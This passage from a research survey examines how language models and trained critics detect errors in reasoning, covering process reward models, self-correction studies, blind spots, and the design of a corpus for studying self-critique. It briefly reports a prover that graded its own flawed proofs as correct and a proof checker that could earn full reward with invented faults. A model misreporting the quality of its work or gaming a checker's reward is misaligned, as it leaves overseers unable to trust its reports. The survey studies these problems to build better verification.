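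But a critique may help even if it has little to do with the problem. When the team shuffled the labels that match critiques to types of mistake, mathematical critiques still raised the mathematics score to 57.3. This gain is about half the gain from science critiques, so some of the apparent transfer may be a general effect of reading about mistakes. The differences are also small given the size of the tests, and one of the two mathematics sets has a margin of error of nearly five points.

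### Critics trained by reinforcement learning

Several teams have trained critics with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for good critiques instead of showing it examples to copy. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used two rewards in *RefCritic*. The first was for a correct verdict on a whole solution. The second was given when the critic correctly judged a solution to be wrong, and was proportional to how many of another model's new attempts were right after it received the critic's advice.

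The second reward addressed an earlier failure. Training a critic on about 10,000 example critiques raised the accuracy of its verdicts on AIME 2025 problems from 51.8% to 80.6%. But the solver, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, improved only from 14.4% to 15.0% when it revised its answers with the critic's help. The solver was wrong about 86% of the time, so a critic could have reached a similar accuracy by rejecting every solution. With both rewards, the revised score reached 21.2%.

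Tang and colleagues trained their critic only on mathematics and tested it on programming problems and GPQA. It helped on both, but less than in mathematics. Their tests outside mathematics measure whether the solver's final answers improve, so they don't show whether the critic identified the real errors.

Other studies go from code to other subjects:

- *Critique-Coder* (2025) describes a model trained partly to solve programming problems and partly to judge solutions. On four logic tasks it scored 4.0 points higher than a model trained only to solve. A model trained only to judge did worse than one trained only to solve.
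- *ReCode* (2025) reports using a reward model from programming experiments to train a solver in mathematics. The solver did 7.4% better, in relative terms, than one trained without rewards for its reasoning.

Both again measure problem-solving. Tests described as "out of domain" can also be close to the training data. In *Critique-RL* (2025), the training problems come from three mathematics collections, and the out-of-domain tests are SVAMP, a set of school word problems, and TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions that are largely mathematical.

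### What might carry over

Kamoi and colleagues attribute the transfer to the PRM's simple output, which is "correct" or "incorrect" whether a step is in symbols or prose. Earlier work trained models to write symbolic proofs, but this improved their general reasoning only a little until the researchers turned the proofs into prose and changed the training method. A PRM never has to write symbols, so the training disrupts it less. This explains why formal training might do little harm, but not what the PRM learns from it.

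Every action in a planning problem has preconditions, such as a ferry being at the right dock. Pisano and Navigli suggest that a PRM that learns to check these may also start to check the conditions of steps in prose. In a sample of 100 cases, they found that PRMs trained with planning data were better at detecting when a solution had set up the problem wrongly. One such solution treated objects as fixed groups and so left out valid arrangements.

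The third possibility is that PRMs mostly learn to be stricter. The lower score for harmless rounding and the drop in accepted solutions on MR-Ben both fit this. Greater strictness can't explain the gain in AUROC on ProcessBench, but that result covers only mathematics.

These explanations predict different things:

- **Scrambled labels.** Researchers could train a PRM on the same formal steps with the labels assigned at random. If its scores on prose still improved, the benefit would come from practice with the output format and not from learning about errors.
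- **Matched errors.** The matched items in the proposed corpus apply a rule without meeting its condition. If PRMs learn to check preconditions, planning data should help more with these errors than with wrong calculations.
- **Adjusted thresholds.** If PRMs only become stricter, a new threshold for the untrained PRM should remove most of the difference between it and the trained one.

More than one explanation may be right. Kamoi and colleagues also trained PRMs on each half of their data separately. Training on the Isabelle proofs raised Llama's score on a test of logic in prose from 39.2 to 44.0, so the PRM learned something that wasn't specific to one kind of formal problem. Training on the logic problems didn't raise the score on grade-school mathematics, which went from 87.6 to 86.8.

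### Arguments without a fixed answer

The tests of PRMs and critics described here all use problems with fixed answers, even in medicine and biology, so they don't show whether training on formal errors helps a checker assess arguments about policy or ethics.

The closest evidence comes from models trained to answer questions rather than find errors. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave every model 5,000 training prompts and varied the source of the prompts and the kind of reward separately, a kind of control the planning study lacks. Training on mathematics, with a program checking the answers, raised a model's win rate on a test of open-ended conversation from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training on conversation instead, with a reward model scoring the replies, raised it to 61.2%.

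More data didn't close the gap. A model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, drawn from many fields, reached only 30.3%. Some skill carried over from mathematics to conversation, but much less than models gained from direct training. The same may be true of finding flaws in an open argument, although a judge model picks the winners of these conversations, and its choices may depend as much on style as on reasoning.

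A solver could still help with part of an open argument. In the minimum-wage example, it could confirm that step 5 needs the unstated premise about losses outweighing gains, but it couldn't determine whether that premise is true. A PRM trained on solver labels might learn to detect the missing premise, or it might reject nearly every ordinary argument, since most leave something unstated. Researchers could test this by having it score many such arguments with and without the missing premise, then comparing the scores for the step that depends on it.

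## How well models criticise their own reasoning

A model that finds errors in other solutions may still miss its own. Self-critique takes three abilities: noticing that something is wrong, locating the error, and repairing it. A model that wrote the jacket solution could locate the error in step 3 but, instead of dividing 80 by 0.8, replace 96 dollars with another wrong price. Many studies report only whether final answers improve, so they don't show which ability the model lacks.

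Checking can also make answers worse. Suppose a model's first answers are right with probability *p*, and checking spoils a share *h* of the right answers and repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones. Then

new accuracy = *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

If a model's checking of its own answers spoils 5% of the right ones and corrects 30% of the wrong ones, a model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 62.5%, but one that starts at 95% falls to about 92%. The better a model is at solving problems, the more accurate its checking has to be to help.

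### Why self-critique may be harder or easier

One obstacle to self-criticism is that a model that gets a step wrong because it lacks some piece of knowledge still lacks that knowledge when it checks the step. Another is that a language model continues the text in front of it, so an error it has already written makes later text that agrees with the error more likely.

Checking an answer can take less work than finding one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes a task in which a model must choose true or false for each of nine variables so that every condition in a list holds. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations, but a single broken condition shows that a proposed answer is wrong.

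Not every problem has such a quick check. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification Mirage* that checking an answer about a medical image may require finding the same detail that the model needed to answer the question.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders's team at OpenAI trained models to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. One summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom is in a video game. Larger models wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often than smaller models did, although people found the larger models' summaries harder to criticise.

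The critiques also helped people find flaws. When a summary contained a flaw that someone had hidden on purpose, labellers found it 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques.

The team then tested whether a model can detect flaws that it doesn't put into words. The model wrote two summaries for the same question, and the team chose between them using either the model's own numerical estimate of whether each summary had a flaw or how serious people judged its written critiques to be. Choosing by the numerical estimate gave better summaries, and this advantage did not shrink in larger models.

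The same was true of the task with true-or-false variables, but the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues warn that a numerical estimate can reflect writing style instead of a flaw the model could name. Still, the result is a reason to score detection and explanation separately, even when a model judges its own work.

### Early failures on reasoning problems

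In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again, all without outside help. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on grade-school mathematics and common-sense questions.

| Model | Subject | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
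| GPT-3.5 | mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | mathematics | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | common sense | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | common sense | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Earlier researchers had reported gains from similar methods, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop. Under this setup, GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. The model never revises a right answer, so *h* is zero and further attempts cannot lower accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, even a guess may turn a wrong answer into a right one.

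Some of the losses came from the prompts. Asking a model to look for problems can push it towards another option, and most of the wrong options in the common-sense test sound relevant. GPT-4-Turbo's common-sense score after one review ranged from 74.5% to 81.5% across three review prompts. Every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per subject, so a drop of 1.5 points is three questions. The results show that unaided review didn't help these models, but they don't show that it always does harm.

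*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding errors and repairing them separately. Its dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, has 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five tasks, such as sorting words and closing brackets in the right order. People labelled the first error in solutions to four of the tasks, with almost perfect agreement, and a program labelled most of the fifth. GPT-4 was the best checker, but it found the first error, or correctly reported none, in only 52.9% of cases. PaLM 2 did so in 17% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt.

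For the repair test, the team told PaLM 2 where its first error was. The model rewrote that step, with up to eight tries to produce something different, and then finished the solution. The team repeated this with randomly chosen locations to measure how much a fresh attempt helped by itself.

| Task | Wrong answers repaired, true location (%) | Wrong answers repaired, random location (%) | Right answers spoiled, true location (%) |
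|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| Closing brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

Knowing the location clearly helped, but the paper's title overstates the result. In every task, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong, and in most tasks about half of the gain could have come from trying again. The formula above implies that, for tracking swapped objects, even this method would help only a model whose first answers are right less than about 87% of the time. That figure is rough because only 45 of the solutions in that task had right answers to begin with.

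Newer models are much better at finding errors on these tasks. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored between 64.3% and 92.0% on the five tasks, compared with 17.1% to 62.3% for GPT-4. But PaLM 2 wrote all the solutions, so these scores measure how well o3 and GPT-4 find another model's errors, and only PaLM 2's own scores measure self-critique.

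### The same error as the model's own or the user's

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, isolated the effect of commitment to earlier text. The same error appears either in the model's own answer, which the model then continues, or in a message from the user, to which it replies. Tsui measured how often the model still reached the right answer and defined the *blind spot* as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when it is the user's)

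A value of 0 means the apparent author makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own answer. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 0.645. The table gives examples from further tests.

| Model | Problems | Right when the error is the user's (%) | Right when the error is its own (%) | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | trivial questions | 99.7 | 42.7 | 0.57 |
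| Claude Sonnet 4 | grade-school mathematics | 97.4 | 65.5 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | PRM800K solutions | 87.7 | 57.6 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-14B | tracking swapped objects | 99.6 | 9.6 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-14B | logical deduction | 85.4 | 26.2 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | tracking swapped objects | 97.3 | 95.0 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | logical deduction | 90.5 | 69.4 | 0.23 |

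The last model was trained on long reasoning texts that include corrections, and its blind spot was much smaller. Reasoning models in general had small or even negative blind spots.

Nobody asked the models to check anything, so the test measures whether they start correcting themselves unprompted. Often they didn't. Adding the word "Wait" after the error raised average accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% for errors in the user's message. Tsui also acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who appears to have written the error from the effect of where it appears, because a user's message always leads to a new reply.

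The training data seems to be the cause. In most of the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined, the typical example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. The blind spot shrank on mathematics too, although more than 98% of the examples were not mathematical. The habit of checking may therefore carry over between fields more easily than the knowledge needed to recognise a particular error.

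In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) also inserted errors into models' reasoning, but found that models often corrected them, even without training on long reasoning. The size of the blind spot may therefore depend on the details of the test.

Both studies used inserted errors. Tsui also showed three small models their own uncorrected natural errors as if a user had written them. The models reached the right answer in only 4% to 11% of cases, so changing the apparent author was not enough to fix most of these errors. The models may have been unable to solve many of the problems at all, in which case a shared blind spot matters more than commitment.

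### Models grading their own proofs

Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge the steps of their own and one another's proofs in Hard2Verify. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own proofs and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own proofs than in the other two models'.

This may be because Gemini's errors are hard to find, rather than because it is lenient towards its own work. GPT-5 also caught its smallest share of errors in Gemini's proofs. All three models, including Claude, caught Claude's errors most easily. Comparing how well models catch their own and others' errors is misleading unless the comparison allows for how hard each model's errors are to find.

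Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of steps each model got right when writing a proof with the share it judged correctly when checking the same proof. The second share was usually higher, which they took as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But the comparison favours checking, because a model can match its writing score by accepting every step. If six of a proof's ten steps are correct, accepting all ten gives the right judgement on six. The result therefore shows that the models usually did better than accepting every step, which is a low standard.

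### Training models to check their own work

Reasoning models often go back over their work before they answer. Von Recum and colleagues tested whether nine open models could recover from disturbances to their reasoning on problems in mathematics, science and logic. They cut off a model's correct reasoning at one of five points, inserted a disturbance such as a wrong step or an invented fact, and let the model continue eight times. The models usually recovered, and larger ones did so more reliably.

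Short expressions of doubt, such as "let me check", played a large part in the recovery. When another model rephrased the reasoning so that fewer of these remained, accuracy fell. Recovering from some disturbances also more than tripled the length of the reasoning. The test was easier for the models than noticing their own misunderstandings would be, because it used only problems that every model had already solved, and a different model wrote the wrong steps.

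Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to judge its own proofs. They first trained a separate checker on proofs that experts had graded 0, 0.5 or 1. At that stage, when the prover wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the checker easily found flaws. They then rewarded the prover for honest assessments as well as for good proofs:

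reward = 0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The score for the self-assessment depends on how close the prover's grade is to the checker's and on whether the faults it describes are real. A worthless proof can receive 0.24 if the prover grades it accurately, but receives 0 if the prover grades it as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives the full score of 1.

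After this training, the prover could improve its proofs by reading its own assessments and trying again. Experts confirmed that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. The training used expert grades for whole proofs and for critiques, so it did not need a label on every step.

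*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to check their own solutions also became better at judging another model's solutions.

The clearest recent measurement comes from agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, found the moment when each of ten agents first had a complete solution. They replayed its commands up to that point and ran the task's official test, which showed whether the solution was right before the agent checked it. The results, averaged over the agents, were:

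- The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases.
- They noticed an error in 61.4% of the wrong solutions.
- They repaired 49.4% of the errors they noticed.
- They accepted 90.3% of the right solutions.

Together, the second and third figures mean that checking led to a repair in about 30% of the wrong solutions. When an agent found no error, its solution was right only 51.5% of the time, partly because most first solutions were wrong, so about as many wrong solutions as right ones passed the check. Even so, the work after the first complete solution raised accuracy by an average of 25 points, whereas accuracy fell in the 2023 study. These agents could run tests and read the output, while the models in the 2023 study had only their own text.

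Luo and colleagues had a stronger model check a weaker model's first solution and repair it if necessary. Training the weaker model on these checks and repairs raised its success rate by 4.5 to 8.6 points more than training it on work done entirely by the stronger model. Training a model on corrections of the kinds of errors it makes seems to be more useful than training it on a better model's checks of its own work.

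### Self-critique in medicine

Jin's team measured self-critique outside mathematics and code. Six fairly small open models answered questions about medical images, such as whether an organ looks abnormal. Each model then judged its own answers in a new conversation, without a reference answer. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

The team tested whether models accept their own errors more readily than others' by having all six judge one another's wrong answers with the authorship hidden. After statistical adjustment for how readily each checker accepts answers and how convincing each writer's errors are, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checker had written it. A checker that accepted half of the other models' comparable errors would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

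Blind spots that affect both answering and checking can explain this, but commitment to earlier text can't, because each check took place in a new conversation. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their first answer, they repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. After five rounds of feedback, the models had corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the answers that were wrong at the start, depending on the dataset.

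A narrower check worked better. The models turned the disagreement between two possible answers into a question about one visible detail, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers they had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

These are short answers about images, and misreading an image is a different problem from reasoning badly. The other evidence from outside mathematics and code covers summaries, common-sense questions, logic puzzles and errors inserted into science problems. None of it covers legal reasoning or arguments with disputed conclusions. Saunders and colleagues warn that critiques may be a poor training signal for subjective tasks, where people with different preferences may never agree that an answer is free of flaws.

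### Invented faults

A critic can also report faults that don't exist, as GPT-5.5 often seems to have done on LSR-Ben. In self-critique, an invented fault can lead the model to replace a correct answer.

Asking for more checks can make models wrongly reject more sound solutions. Tyen and colleagues found this when models judged every step separately instead of judging the whole solution at once. They suggest that each extra judgement is another chance to report a mistake. The same applies to repeated checks of a whole proof. In its highest-compute setting, DeepSeekMath-V2 kept working until a proof passed all 64 checks or it ran out of rounds. If each check wrongly rejected 1% of sound proofs, independently of the others, a sound proof would pass all 64 only 53% of the time (0.99⁶⁴).

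A model can invent faults in a flawed solution and still score well on detection, because its verdict is right. Shao and colleagues noticed that their proof checker could earn full reward this way if it gave the right grade. They therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the reported faults were real and supported the grade. Using its judgements in training raised the average quality score of the first checker's critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, without making the grades less accurate. The second checker also assigned those quality scores, so the first may partly have learned to write critiques that the second rates highly.

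### Using a different model as the critic

The medical results suggest that a different model is more likely to catch an error than the model that made it. How much a second model helps depends on whether the two miss the same errors. If two critics each miss 40% of errors, 16% get past both when their misses are independent, but 40% do when they miss the same ones. A second critic also adds false alarms. If each wrongly rejects 10% of sound solutions, again independently, rejecting every solution that either critic rejects would discard 19% of the sound ones.

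Huang and colleagues found that debate between copies of one model was less accurate than a majority vote. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers to grade-school mathematics problems and were right 83.0% of the time after two rounds, which took nine responses. A majority vote over nine separate answers was right 88.2% of the time.

Using a different model as the critic helps only if that model is good enough at finding errors. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted most of the wrong steps in the stronger models' proofs, so it would have caught fewer errors in GPT-5's proofs than GPT-5 did itself.

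The table gives invented figures for the share of errors that each model catches. They show how to separate a model's skill as a critic from its leniency towards its own reasoning.

| Critic | Errors by model A (%) | Errors by model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 80 |
| Model B | 45 | 55 |

On average, models A and B catch 52.5% of their own errors and 62.5% of each other's. A is the better critic and its errors are harder to find, but these differences cancel out because each model appears once as critic and once as writer in both averages. The remaining gap of 10 percentage points is a disadvantage in judging one's own work. B catches more of its own errors than of A's, but this doesn't rule out leniency, because its own errors are easier to find.

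### What a corpus must record

A dataset for studying self-critique has to identify the model that wrote each solution, including its version and reasoning setting. Tsui could test models on their own natural errors because ProcessBench and RewardBench 2, the datasets that supplied those errors, record which model wrote each answer. The model also has to remain available, since it can't judge its own work once its developer has withdrawn it.

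The corpus also needs both sound and flawed solutions from each model, to test whether the model accepts sound reasoning and finds errors. *When Verification Fails* (2026) describes a self-critique test on science and competition mathematics that uses GPT-4o-mini because that model produces both kinds.

For every flawed solution, the corpus should record how often the model that wrote it solves the same problem when it tries again. If a model misuses the 20% discount once but solves the jacket problem in seven of eight other attempts, the error was a slip, and checking has a good chance of catching it. If the model never solves the problem, it may lack the knowledge to see what is wrong. Eight attempts are too few to be sure that a model can't solve a problem, because one that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all eight 43% of the time. It would fail all 64 of the attempts that Zhou and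 colleagues used about 0.1% of the time.

Finally, the corpus should record how the critic saw the solution. Researchers could then compare four conditions:

| | Shown as the critic's own earlier answer | Shown as someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| **The critic wrote it** | shared blind spots and commitment | shared blind spots only |
| **Another model wrote it** | commitment only | neither |

Tsui's main experiment compares the two conditions in the bottom row, and the cross-checks by Jin and colleagues compare the two in the right-hand column. Testing all four conditions on the same problems, with separate scores for noticing, locating and repairing each error, would show which obstacle matters more at each stage. The proposed corpus could include this test if its critics also wrote some of its solutions.
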